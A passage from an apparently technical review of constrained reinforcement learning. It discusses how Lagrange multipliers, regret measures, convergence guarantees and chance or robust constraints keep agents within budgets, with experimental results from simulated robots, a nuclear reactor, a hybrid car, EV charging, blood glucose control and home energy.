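Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore describe λ as a memory of the deficit. With η = 0.5 and T₀ = 10, a λ of 1 means the agent is 20 steps behind, and it switches activity once the deficit exceeds that. With η = 0.05, it would wait until it was 200 steps behind. A smaller η brings the long-run reward closer to the best possible value but lets deficits grow larger before the agent acts on them.

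This works much like hunger. The signal grows while an animal neglects a need, eventually interrupts what the animal is doing, and fades as the animal meets the need. When two needs compete, the animal acts on the stronger signal.

But hunger depends largely on the body's present condition, as does the drive in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, whereas λ depends on the past. Suppose a budget allows a battery to be flat for 2.5% of all steps. If the battery is flat for 100 steps, the accumulated violation rises by 97.5, and each later step with charge lowers it by 0.025. λ therefore takes 3,900 such steps to return to its earlier value, although the battery may be full again after ten. A long run of steps with charge also lowers λ, so the agent can later neglect the need for a while, though clipping λ at zero limits this effect.

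Hunger prompts an animal to eat, but the multiplier for a cost on leaving the target charge range rises in the same way whether the battery is empty or overfull. The agent therefore has to observe its charge to know whether to seek the charger or avoid it. Separate costs for deficiency and excess would give each its own multiplier.

### Multipliers that keep changing in use

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) has since extended state augmentation beyond small examples, to simulated buildings that share a power grid. Each building has solar panels and a battery and can postpone some of its demand. Together, the buildings must keep their average grid use below a fixed share of peak demand. Each building updates its own λ for this limit and averages it with its neighbors' values at every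 step.

Each building must also meet its own demand in the long run, so its average unmet demand must be zero. The multiplier for this requirement, ν, can be positive or negative, so unlike the multiplier for an out-of-band cost, it shows whether the building has postponed demand or met it early. The requirement resembles a set point, but because it averages signed deviations, a later surplus can cancel a long shortage.

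The researchers set the grid limit at 27% of peak demand and trained 414 policies, each with a different fixed pair of λ and ν. Only seven stayed within the limit without letting postponed demand grow indefinitely. Policies that took the multipliers as inputs met both requirements over 3,000 steps, at a cost within 0.2% of a centrally coordinated version, but only when the buildings shared their multipliers. Without sharing, the buildings stayed within the limit by postponing demand forever, and λ rose to its cap of 15 in the two buildings with the highest demand. Because the trained policies respond to λ rather than to the budget itself, a designer can change the budget without retraining them.

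Their bound on the violation assumes that a building's average grid use changes gradually with λ. The monitoring problem breaks this assumption, because the time spent at R1 jumps when λ₁ passes 1. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues argue that neural networks satisfy the assumption naturally. A network does smooth out such a jump, but its policy near the jump is then not the best one for the current λ. The bound includes a separate allowance for this error, and that allowance grows with the number of buildings.

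*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a multiplier, λ, to a network trained without one. The network adapts to an unfamiliar task using the history of its own attempts, with its weights frozen. An extra output predicts the immediate cost of each action, and the method multiplies the action's probability by exp(−λ × predicted cost) and rescales the results. The multiplier starts at zero and changes after each episode according to how far the cost was above or below the budget.

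In five simulated environments, this method had a lower average cost than the baseline without a multiplier, but a lower final return in four of them. Some of the difference was due to something other than the multiplier. When Kwon and colleagues compared the method with the same network at λ = 0, the multiplier lowered the average cost in four environments and raised it in the fifth, where a four-legged robot had to stay under a hidden speed limit. In that environment, the multiplier reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21% to 18% but raised the average excess per episode from 1.56 to 2.23.

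They don't claim that the method will meet the budget, and they note that it can't predict costs beyond the next step. This would be a serious limitation for a battery, because leaving the charger too early incurs no cost at the next step, so even a high λ would not discourage it.

### Averaging the policies

A designer can average the policies that training produced instead of updating λ forever. Primal-dual theory usually covers such a *mixture policy*, in which the agent draws one saved policy at random and follows it. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this requires storing every policy, and that the constraint holds only on average over the draw.

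Under each of the six policies in the table's six-epoch cycle, the agent never visits at least one place. If it draws one of these policies and keeps it, it spends a third of its time at each place in expectation, but in every run it either never charges or never cools down.

Averaging the action probabilities doesn't work either. Only one of the six policies stays at R1, so the averaged policy stays there with probability 1/6. It spends about 27% of its time at R1 and 27% at R2, and misses both requirements.

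The designer has to average the policies' occupation measures, which describe how each policy divides its time. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) notes that the average is always the occupation measure of some single policy. In the monitoring problem, we can find that policy by counting moves. Over the six epochs, the agent leaves R0 equally often in each direction, and it stays at R1 and R2 as often as it leaves them. The averaged policy therefore chooses each move with probability 1/2, as the best policy does.

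Counting is practical only when there are few enough states to list. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* uses the averaged policy in a proof, but its algorithm never computes it. Averaging the weights of neural networks does not average their behavior, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it difficult to describe the average policy without storing every policy in it.

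### Violations that cancel

Averages also hide violations during training. Researchers often measure an algorithm by its *regret*, which is how far its policies fall short, summed over all training episodes. Regret for a constraint is usually the sum of J_C − d, so an episode under budget can offset one over budget. If the budget is 25 and the expected cost alternates between 45 and 5, the sum returns to zero after every second episode. *Strong regret* sums max(0, J_C − d) instead, and in this example it reaches 10,000 after 1,000 episodes.

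In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) developed the first efficient primal-dual method whose strong regret provably grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They add two terms to the Lagrangian, both weighted by a small number τ. One rewards *entropy*, or randomness in the policy's actions, and the other shrinks λ slightly at each update. Together, these terms damp the kind of oscillation seen in the coin collector's choice between two routes.

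The extra terms also move the resting point. The multiplier stops changing when the violation equals τλ, so with τ = 0.1 and λ near 1, the coin collector's cost would settle near 5.1 instead of at its limit of 5. A smaller τ reduces this error but also reduces the friction.

In a small random problem with five states and five actions, the standard method kept oscillating and violating its constraint, while the modified one settled. Changing the standard method's learning rate made the oscillations faster or slower but not smaller. The standard method still scored better on the usual measure of regret, because that measure lets errors in opposite directions cancel.

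The guarantee is weak. Strong regret grows at most as K^0.93 over K episodes, so the bound on average violation shrinks only as K^−0.07. Halving that bound takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. The method did better in simulation, with settings that the researchers tuned by experiment instead of taking them from the theorem.

Later methods improve on this bound. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) makes the agent aim below its budget by a margin that shrinks over time. The total strong violation then stays nearly constant as the number of episodes T grows, while the strong regret in reward grows no faster than about T^(5/6). Early in training, when the margin is widest, the agent gets less return than its budget would allow. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) instead changes the multiplier's update to accumulate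 only positive estimated violations, so episodes that stay under budget don't offset later ones that exceed it.

### Making the last policy converge

A designer who deploys a single trained policy needs *last-iterate convergence*, which means the current policy's return approaches the best feasible return and its constraint violation approaches zero. Müller and colleagues proved this for their method. In October 2026, Lu and colleagues proved it with faster rates and for a wider class of problems.

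Lu and colleagues illustrate the idea with two options. The first earns 1 coin. The second earns nothing but meets a need, and the agent must choose it at least 70% of the time. Without an entropy term, the best policy always takes the first option when λ is below 1 and the second when λ is above 1. With an entropy weight of τ, the odds of choosing the second option are exp((λ − 1)/τ). For τ = 0.01, the agent chooses the second option 50% of the time at λ = 1, 70% at λ = 1.0085 and 88% at λ = 1.02.

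Each λ now has exactly one best policy, so finding the right λ is enough to find the right policy. But the algorithm has to find λ very precisely, because an error of 0.001 changes the agent's choice probabilities by about two percentage points. A smaller τ makes the policy even more sensitive to errors in λ.

Their method, *dual descent*, adjusts λ according to how much the best, or nearly best, policy for the current λ violates the constraint. When the updates end, it discards the policy from the training loop and solves the problem again for the final λ. In the two-option example, an ordinary primal-dual method was still oscillating after 1,000 updates. Dual descent with one policy update per λ converged after 950 updates, and computing the final policy took 50 more.

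The guarantees differ greatly in how much computation they need. The table gives the growth in the number of policy updates as the allowed error ε shrinks, ignoring logarithmic factors:

| Method | Policy updates | Increase needed to halve the error | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times | Episodes of fixed length |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times | Runs must be able to start in any state |
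| Dual descent, one policy update per λ | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times | Solves for the policy again at the end |
| The same, from a good first policy | 1/ε³·⁵ | 11 times | Must solve the first problem accurately |
| Dual descent, policy nearly solved for each λ | 1/ε² | 4 times | Many policy updates for each λ |

The second row refers to *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group. Its restriction matters for an agent with needs. Unlike dual descent, the method would require the coin collector to start some training runs in every position and at every energy level, including with an empty battery.

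All the methods in the table assume strict feasibility. The main results for dual descent also assume that the states and actions are few enough to list and that the algorithm can evaluate each policy exactly. Lu and colleagues extend the theory to policies that use a fixed set of features, but the error from those features must shrink in proportion to ε⁴. For an ε of 0.1, that is about 0.0001, up to a constant factor. They have no such result for neural networks in general.

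Even a fully converged policy meets its budget only on average over runs, so an agent that can't survive a bad run needs a different constraint.

Beyond the two-option example, Lu and colleagues compared dual descent with five other methods on two grid worlds, one with 21 states and one with 25. They tuned each method separately and kept only settings whose final policy exceeded its constraint by at most 0.001. Dual descent converged fastest and did not oscillate. They have not yet tested it on large control tasks, where the agent would have to estimate its costs from experience.

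## How well the bounds have held in experiments

An algorithm can meet its budget on average over training while its final policy misses it badly, or the reverse. Whether a bound has held therefore depends on which of the two a study measures.

### Three measures of violation

Suppose a coin collector trains for 1,000 episodes with a budget of 25 per episode. Its deviation cost is 125 in each of the first 200 episodes and 25 in each of the others. A test of the final policy then gives a cost of 15 in nine episodes and 115 in one. We can measure its violations in three ways:

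- *Violation summed over training* adds up the excess cost of all training episodes, which is 200 × 100 = 20,000.
- *Violation by the final policy* compares that policy's average cost with the budget. The average is exactly 25, so there is no violation.
- *The worst episode* is the highest cost in any single test, which is 115, or more than four times the budget.

The sum over training matters for a robot that learns while running on its own battery, but hardly matters for one that learns in a simulator. The worst episode matters most if a single deep deficit would destroy the agent.

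Methods that learn the multiplier λ tend to do poorly on total constraint violation over training. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) notes that they often allow violations during training, because the current λ may favor an unsafe policy. The total should count only the amounts above the limit, because amounts below it can otherwise cancel them out, as *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out.

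The second measure depends on which policy a study counts as the result. Some studies report the best policy saved during training, which can be much better than the last one. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), an agent controls a system such as a pendulum and decides how long to wait between control updates. With a learned multiplier and a budget of 0.01, the violation rate for the pendulum was 8% with the best saved policies and 43% with the final ones. The final policies' rates had a standard deviation of 49 percentage points across runs, close to the maximum possible for that average, so some runs must have had almost no violations while others had them almost all the time. For a quadrotor, the violation rate was 35% with the best saved policies and 59% with the final ones.

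The same study trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart. Its best saved policies had almost no violations, but many episodes under the final policies ended early. The average cost used to update λ did not reflect this failure.

### A benchmark of 2,480 runs

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared learned multipliers with fixed ones by training PPO on eight simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. In four tasks, a small robot navigates while avoiding certain areas and objects. In the other four, a walking or running robot moves forward as fast as it can under a speed limit. The results below come from the paper's March 2026 revision.

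They trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds for each multiplier and task. From these 2,000 runs they chose the most suitable fixed multiplier for each of two budgets per task. They then compared these multipliers with the standard gradient update and PID control in another 480 runs. Each run lasted 35 million steps.

The table gives the average return over the last 5% of training, with the average cost in parentheses. An asterisk marks a cost above the budget.

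| Task | Budget | Fixed λ | Gradient update | PID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointCircle | 10 | 43.4 (3.91) | 42.4 (9.61) | 41.3 (4.10) |
| PointCircle | 25 | 45.2 (4.75) | 41.8 (19.94) | 46.1 (23.37) |
| PointGoal | 10 | 5.8 (8.49) | 6.6 (9.06) | 22.3 (27.47)* |
| PointGoal | 25 | 23.8 (25.48)* | 22.8 (25.52)* | 24.7 (30.84)* |
| PointButton | 10 | 0.3 (11.39)* | 0.5 (7.78) | 3.8 (15.56)* |
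| PointButton | 25 | 3.8 (14.11) | 5.6 (26.73)* | 5.4 (24.85) |
| PointPush | 10 | 0.9 (11.88)* | 0.6 (8.88) | 2.0 (10.68)* |
| PointPush | 25 | 5.0 (28.05)* | 4.4 (25.35)* | 5.5 (20.36) |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 (6.31) | 1,683 (24.54) | 1,444 (26.56)* |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 (428.91)* | 1,683 (357.75) | 1,713 (347.49) |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 (2.96) | 3,128 (22.64) | 3,132 (29.82)* |
| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 (410.22)* | 3,400 (381.70) | 4,089 (417.78)* |
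| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 (4.82) | 2,746 (22.26) | 2,965 (16.76) |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 (283.79) | 2,940 (315.36) | 3,366 (386.97) |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 (0.52) | 3,387 (27.75)* | 3,332 (18.60) |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 (506.27)* | 2,727 (323.48) | 2,204 (376.74) |

The gradient update met the budget in 12 of 16 cases and never exceeded it by more than 11%. PID control met it in 9 cases and sometimes exceeded it by much more. On PointGoal with a budget of 10, the gradient update ended at a cost of 9.06 and PID control at 27.47. PID control earned more than three times the return there, but only by exceeding the budget.

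Spoor and colleagues tested PID control at only one setting, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term, so their result doesn't show that PID control is worse in general. Stooke and colleagues reduced oscillation with proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. When the cost is 20 above the budget, an integral gain of 0.0001 adds 0.002 to λ at each update, while the gradient update's learning rate of 0.035 would add 0.7.

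If λ changes once per 20,000-step epoch, a run has 1,750 updates, and the integral term takes 500 updates to raise λ by 1 at that excess. The PointGoal results suggest that λ was still too low when training ended, because cutting the budget from 25 to 10 reduced the cost under PID control only from 30.84 to 27.47.

Costs also varied widely between runs. On HalfCheetah with a budget of 25, PID control had an average cost of 16.76 and a standard deviation of 28.28 across ten runs. Costs can't be negative, so a spread this wide means at least one run ended over budget. A designer who trains one agent may therefore get one that exceeds the budget, even though the average cost is below it. For this reason, Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter budget than they need.

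### What the return-cost curves say about a budget

The runs with fixed multipliers also show how much return a policy can earn at each cost. On PointCircle, the return falls steeply as the cost drops below about 20, but hardly changes above that level. On PointButton, the return changes with cost at a fairly constant rate. On Hopper, it changes steeply below a cost of about 25, more gradually up to about 300, and then steeply again.

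A designer can tighten the budget and lose little return where the curve is flat. On PointCircle, for instance, a budget near 20 would make sense even if any cost up to 150 were tolerable. The tolerable deviation is worth measuring more carefully where the curve is steep, because a small change in the budget has a large effect there.

The same budget can be strict in one task and lenient in another. With the gradient update, lowering the budget from 25 to 10 cut the return on PointGoal from 22.8 to 6.6 but did not reduce it on PointCircle. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task with budgets from both the steep and flat parts of its curve of return against budget, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal. Their early results with another algorithm, soft actor-critic, gave different curves, so the return lost to a tighter budget depends on the algorithm as well as the task.

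A designer could use a few runs with fixed multipliers in the same way before setting a budget for a battery. The curve would show how many fewer coins the agent would collect under a tighter limit, but not how much deviation the battery can withstand.

### Coolant temperatures in a power plant

Some studies constrain physical quantities that resemble bodily needs more closely than speed or contact with hazards does. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent to set the output of a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear reactor to follow the changing demand for power. The agent's reward is the negative squared difference between demand and output.

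Changes in power also change the coolant temperatures, and repeated temperature swings can damage components. The agent must keep the coolant above a minimum temperature where it enters a heat exchanger and below a maximum where it leaves. Both limits vary over time, and the agent observes them.

Each limit has a yes-or-no cost. To keep the chance of ever crossing a limit below δ, Sun and colleagues set its discounted budget to δ(1 − γ). For episodes of 2,250 steps, their derivation requires a γ of at least about 0.9974. With that γ and a δ of 5%, the budget would be 0.00013, which is so close to zero that the multiplier λ would rarely fall even if their method allowed it. In their method, the multipliers start at zero and can only rise, which is meant to prevent oscillation.

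Early in training, the agent followed demand and ignored the temperature limits, so both multipliers rose sharply. As violations became rarer, the multipliers rose more slowly and the reward declined. Over 30 test episodes, the final policy spent 0.15% of the time outside the limits. A policy network with a memory of earlier states reacted more slowly to changes in the limits and spent 8% of the time outside them.

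Fixed multipliers also worked well if they were large enough. The violation rate was 37% with a multiplier of 0.1, 9% with 0.2, and between 0.3% and 0.5% with multipliers of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The learned multipliers ended near the upper end of this range, so the main benefit of learning them was to avoid the search for a good fixed value.

Even a violation rate of 0.15% exceeds the budget. It amounts to about 3.4 violating steps per episode, while meeting the budget would keep the average below δ, which is a probability and so at most 1. Most episodes could still be free of violations if a few bad ones account for the total, but the average rate isn't enough to tell.

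The researchers also gave the agent a harder test in a more realistic simulator. The agent had trained on a fast approximation of this simulator, because the full version takes days to compute a single change in power. In the full simulator, the agent followed demand well until the inlet temperature approached its limit. The agent's actions then began to oscillate and made other parts of the plant unstable, even though the researchers had limited how far the output could change per step. They suspect that the approximation, built from smooth changes in demand, does not capture how strongly reactor power responds to abrupt ones.

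### Battery charge in a hybrid car

The hybrid-car study by Yan and colleagues sets upper and lower limits on one internal variable, the battery charge. The agent controls the engine power of a simulated Toyota Prius on a standard 10.93-kilometer test drive and must save fuel while keeping the charge within the narrowing band described earlier. The budget for deviations from the band, summed over all steps, is 1.5 per trip, with charge measured as a fraction of capacity, so the charge could be one percentage point outside the band for 150 steps.

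The researchers trained six algorithms with PID-controlled multipliers. They also tried CVPO, which computes an improved set of action probabilities within the budget and then trains the policy network to match it. The table shows the best policy saved for each algorithm:

| Algorithm | Cost (budget 1.5) | Fuel, liters per 100 km | Final charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPG | 1.16 | 3.95 | 51.1% |
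| CPO | 1.09 | 4.15 | 52.5% |
| CVPO | 1.47 | 4.24 | 51.6% |
| PPO | 1.49 | 4.30 | 51.1% |
| SAC | 355.51 | 10.23 | 100% |
| TRPO | 333.04 | 0.00 | −53.0% |
| FOCOPS | 333.04 | 0.00 | −53.0% |

Four of the seven algorithms found a policy that met the budget, and the other three failed in opposite ways. With SAC, the car burned more than twice as much fuel as with the successful policies and ended with a full battery. With TRPO and FOCOPS, it never used the engine and drained the battery below zero charge, which the simulator allowed but is impossible in a real battery. The two kinds of failure had similar costs, so a designer could not tell from the total alone which one had occurred.

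The training curves show cost and reward but not λ. With PPO, the cost swung widely once in the first 200 epochs and then stayed close to 1.5. With TRPO and FOCOPS, it dropped to about 36 within the first 18 epochs but later rose to about 333.

DDPG produced the most economical policy in the table, but its training ended at a cost of about 487. Yan and colleagues suggest looking for its best policy in the first 230 epochs. This works if the designer can test saved policies before using one, but not if the agent keeps learning in a real car. The researchers gave all the algorithms the same values for shared settings and note that other settings might improve the results.

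### Power use in underwater vehicles

A limit on power use is only an upper bound, but it does require an agent to stay within an energy budget while doing a separate task. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* tests three simulated vehicles that either hold a position or follow one of three paths. The cost is the average electrical power of the thrusters, in watts. The multiplier rose in the first part of training, while the vehicles exceeded the power limit, and then fell and settled.

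The trained policies used 14% to 65% less power than policies trained on the task alone, usually with similar success. A fixed bonus for gentle actions was much less reliable and increased power use in six of the twelve combinations of vehicle and task.

The clearest loss in performance occurred when a vehicle with tilting propellers had to hold its position. The constraint reduced its power from 1,908 to 751 watts, but its success rate fell from 71% to 56%. The paper doesn't give the budget in watts, so we can't tell whether the vehicles met it or how accurately a designer could choose the final power level.

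### Power tracking in vehicle charging

In the charging study by Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues, the set point is part of the task, which is to follow a planned power level. One constraint sets a zero budget for transformer overload, and a second requires drivers' average satisfaction to reach 0.98 during training, where 1 means every car leaves as full as expected.

Besides the site with 20 charging ports, the researchers simulated a district with 600 ports and 122 transformers. They updated both multipliers with proportional and integral terms. To leave a safety margin, they trained the controller with transformer limits 5% below the real ones.

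The controller overloaded transformers at both locations early in training. At the small site, it overloaded them more than the existing rule, which charges cars in turn. The overload multiplier soon settled in the district but was still rising slowly at the small site at the end of training. The satisfaction multiplier rose while service was below its target and then slowly fell toward zero.

After training, the researchers tested five controllers per location, each trained with a different seed, on the same 100 days:

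| Measure | District, existing rule | District, learned | Small site, existing rule | Small site, learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overload, kWh per day | 3.59 | 0.0017 | 1.86 | 0.0014 |
| Days with any overload | 77% | 0.4% | 49% | 0.6% |
| Worst excess, kW | 34.2 | 3.2 | 19.3 | 1.6 |
| Average satisfaction | 0.959 | 0.989 | 0.974 | 0.985 |

This is strong evidence that a final policy can come very close to a budget of zero, and the worst excesses were also small. But the satisfaction constraint applies to an average over cars, and at the small site 2.1% of cars still left with less than 80% of the expected charge.

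The learned multipliers were not essential to this result. In the district, fixed multipliers of 100 for overload and 50 for satisfaction worked as well as learned ones. In shorter runs at the small site, keeping the multipliers at their starting values of 10 and 5 gave better tracking and service than learning did, with no clear difference in overload. But raising the satisfaction multiplier to 50 while leaving the overload multiplier at 10 increased overload to about 1 kilowatt-hour per day. Fixed multipliers can therefore work well, but the designer has to find suitable values for each site.

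Sensor errors caused larger problems. When data from the charging ports arrived 15 minutes late, the share of days with an overload at the small site rose from 0.6% to 22.6%. An agent with an incorrect reading of its own battery level could face a similar problem, because its policy depends on that reading.

### Blood glucose

Blood glucose is the most literal example of homeostasis in this research. Too much is harmful, and too little can quickly become life-threatening. Many controllers include the target in the reward. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, for example, uses a target of 120 milligrams per deciliter. The reward is the negative squared relative deviation from 120 while glucose is between 80 and 180, and −10 outside that range. One step outside the range is therefore penalized as much as 40 steps at 180.

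*Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024) sets explicit upper and lower limits on glucose in a simulated patient. Meals raise the patient's glucose, and the agent injects insulin to lower it. The insulin acts after a long delay and can't be removed once injected. The study also gives the controller an inaccurate model of the patient, in which insulin disappears about 40% faster than it does in the simulation. A controller that relies on this model could inject a second dose while the first is still working.

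*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) uses the same glucose model with a set point of 138 mg/dl. It handles the limits with a precomputed safe region and a safe backup policy instead of a multiplier.

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian, which learns its multiplier. The simulated patients came from three age groups and had three combinations of diabetes type and treatment. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals, so it can raise or lower glucose, although patients don't always follow its advice. The cost is based on predicted glucose over the next two hours because doses and meals take time to act. It weights low glucose more heavily than high glucose and adds a penalty for intervening too often.

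Policies that met their constraints on the training patients often violated them on new patients. People differ in how they absorb and respond to insulin, and the agent can't observe these differences directly. The multiplier λ reflects how the training patients respond, and it no longer changes once training ends. Kwon, Lamp and Feng partly corrected this by blocking actions that a model predicted to be dangerous. For PPO-Lagrangian and another strong method, this raised the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13% to 14%.

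Infrequent measurements can also hide violations, since a constraint cost measured only when the agent acts could miss a dangerous level between two decisions. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) simulates treatment of sepsis and dangerously low blood pressure, with the patient's condition changing continuously between irregularly timed treatment decisions. Its tests include PPO and TRPO with learned multipliers. For sepsis, it tracks blood lactate over the whole course of treatment as a separate measure of safety.

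### From hazards to bodily needs

In many hazard tasks, an agent can avoid violations by doing very little. In an extreme case from the charging study, CPO was trained without any requirement to serve drivers, and it avoided all overload at the small site by delivering only 12 kilowatt-hours per day, compared with 122 for the controller with learned multipliers. An agent whose energy falls at every step can't protect itself by doing nothing. A high λ penalizes deviation heavily, but the agent still has to discover how to recharge.

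Caution can also cause violations when a need has both a lower and an upper limit. An agent that charges more than necessary to avoid an empty battery may exceed the upper limit, whereas a robot that stays farther from a hazard than necessary loses some return but remains safe. The low violation rates in hazard tasks therefore probably overstate how well the same methods would regulate energy or temperature.

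The hybrid car experiment is the closest match to a homeostatic problem because it has a two-sided limit on an internal variable and a separate task. But its trip has a fixed length, and success by four of seven algorithms is weak evidence for an agent that must run indefinitely. The glucose studies also have two-sided limits, but regulating glucose is the whole task, so the agent never has to choose between its need and another source of reward.

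All of these results come from simulations. The bounds held less well when conditions differed from training, as with the reactor in its full simulator, the chargers that received late data, and the new diabetes patients. A real battery also ages, so a charging policy that met its budget when the battery was new may not meet it a year later.

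## Limits that must hold at every moment

A room that cools to 18 °C in the evening can be warm again by morning, but a robot whose battery runs out far from its charger is stuck. An expected-cost budget allows both, as long as the average cost over all runs stays within the budget. Researchers use stricter constraints for levels that an agent must never cross, and some also correct the agent's actions before they take effect.

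### Chance, robust and state-wise constraints

Let C be the total deviation cost of one run. The usual budget limits its average, E[C] ≤ d. A *chance constraint* instead limits how often a run may exceed the budget:

P(C > d) ≤ δ

where δ is a small probability. The policy in Tetteh and Fleming's example, which costs 100 in one episode out of ten, meets its average budget of 25 but fails a chance constraint with δ = 5%.

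With a yes-or-no cost and a budget of zero, the constraint limits the share of runs that ever leave the band. Mestres and colleagues write it as

P(the state stays in the safe set at every step) ≥ 1 − δ

An algorithm can estimate this probability by scoring each complete run 1 if it stays in the set and 0 if it doesn't. But rare failures take many runs to measure. The bound in their proof requires more than 100,000 runs per policy update to estimate the probability within one percentage point with 99% confidence, although fewer may be enough in practice.

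The right action can now depend on what happened earlier in the run. A coin collector that has used 24 units of a budget of 25 has to be more careful than one at the same position, with the same energy, that has used none. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) therefore lets the policy depend on the run's history as well as its current state.

A chance constraint can also make deliberate failure optimal. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two options. Trying has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time, while giving up has no cost and always fails. If the required success rate is 25%, the policy with the lowest expected cost gives up on half of its runs. Similarly, a coin collector with δ = 5% could plan to strand itself on the 5% of runs where returning to the pad would lose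 it the most coins.

Schmid and colleagues consider this trade acceptable when a violation can be reversed, as with comfort in a building, but not for crashes. They therefore count only the costs of successful runs, so that giving up does not lower the cost. In a simulated delivery task with a required success rate of 60%, this lowered the average control cost of successful deliveries from 21.8 to 19.7.

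All these probabilities rest on assumptions about the world, such as when a driver leaves home. A *distributionally robust* chance constraint must hold for every distribution ν near the assumed one, ν̂:

P_ν(C > d) ≤ δ for every ν with W(ν, ν̂) ≤ ε

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the home-energy study by Yuan and colleagues, ε is 0.01, which corresponds to a shift of about 15 minutes in one departure or 5 kilometers in one trip.

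A *state-wise* constraint sets a limit for each starting state s:

E[C | start in s] ≤ d for every s from which some policy can meet the limit

Easy starting states can then no longer offset hard ones. The constraint still averages over runs from the same state, so low-cost runs can offset high-cost ones unless d is zero. In that case, practically every run must have zero cost, because the cost is never negative.

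### From a probability to a tighter average

The home-energy study applies a robust chance constraint to two needs in a simulated house in Wellington, New Zealand. The temperature should stay between 20 and 24 °C from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. and between 16 and 28 °C at other times. Temperature deviations outside these ranges have a budget of 14 degree-hours per week. The car has to leave at least 80% charged. At most 10% of weeks may exceed each need's budget.

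A multiplier update needs an expected cost, not a probability. Yuan and colleagues proved that the robust chance constraint holds whenever the average meets a tighter budget:

E[C] ≤ d − εL − B/√δ

L is the most that C can change per unit of change in the driving pattern, and B is half the difference between the highest and lowest possible values of C. The proof has three steps:

1. Moving from the assumed distribution to another within ε raises the average cost by at most εL.
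2. The variance of C is at most B² under any distribution.
3. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that C exceeds its average by B/√δ or more is at most δ/(1 + δ), which is below δ.

For the small δ a designer would want, the proven margin is too large to be useful. If δ is 1/4 or less, B/√δ is at least 2B, which is the whole range of possible costs. A policy can then meet the tighter budget only if no run could exceed the original budget anyway.

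In practice, the researchers replace B with the standard deviation of recent episode costs, a substitution the proof doesn't cover. Their tightened comfort budget is 34% of the original, or about 4.8 degree-hours per week, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.9. Lowering δ from 10% to 5% would push the tightened budget below the controller's average cost.

The learner is soft actor-critic with one multiplier per need. It divides each excess over the tightened budget by the original budget before updating the multiplier, and its cost critics don't discount future costs. Each training day starts with a search within distance ε for a driving pattern that would raise the costs.

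### The guard and the Wellington test

The tighter budget still applies to whole weeks. To protect individual hours, a *guard* uses a model of the house to predict the next indoor temperature under each action. If the prediction is outside the band, the guard changes the heat pump setting as little as possible to keep the temperature inside it.

The guard calculates the car's minimum charge by working backward from departure. The charger can add about 10 percentage points per hour, so if three charging hours remain after the current one, the battery must be at least about 50% full when the current hour ends. If the policy's action would leave the battery below that level, the guard raises the charging power, up to the charger's limit.

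The researchers trained the controller on data from 2023 and compared it with four others on data from 2024, using forecasts with realistic errors. The planner in the table solves a new optimization problem every hour. The two PPO controllers use fixed penalties, and one of them also corrects the heat pump one step ahead.

| Controller | Annual cost, NZ$ | Hours outside comfort band | Weeks over comfort budget | Days car left undercharged |
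| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned, with guard | 3,266 | 103 | 0% | 0 |
| Rule-based | 3,575 | 329 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Planner | 2,683 | 1,443 | 3.8% | 4 |
| PPO with correction | 3,062 | 726 | 29.6% | 0 |
| PPO | 3,260 | 3,325 | 73.8% | 73 |

The learned controller cost 8.6% less than the rule-based one and spent 69% fewer hours outside the comfort band. Yuan and colleagues call it the cheapest feasible controller. The planner cost NZ$583 less and met both chance constraints, but they ruled it infeasible because they also required the car to be ready every day. The planner assumed an 8 a.m. departure, whereas the guard's formula takes the departure time as given, so better information may explain part of the difference.

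To separate the effects of the guard and the multipliers, the researchers removed parts of the method and repeated the test with perfect forecasts:

| Version | Annual cost, NZ$ | Hours outside comfort band | Days car left undercharged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 3,273 | 104 | 0 |
| No tightened budget or harder driving patterns | 3,109 | 103 | 0 |
| Fixed penalty instead of multipliers | 3,107 | 119 | 0 |
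| Guard only after training | 3,070 | 196 | 0 |
| No guard | 3,025 | 877 | 122 |

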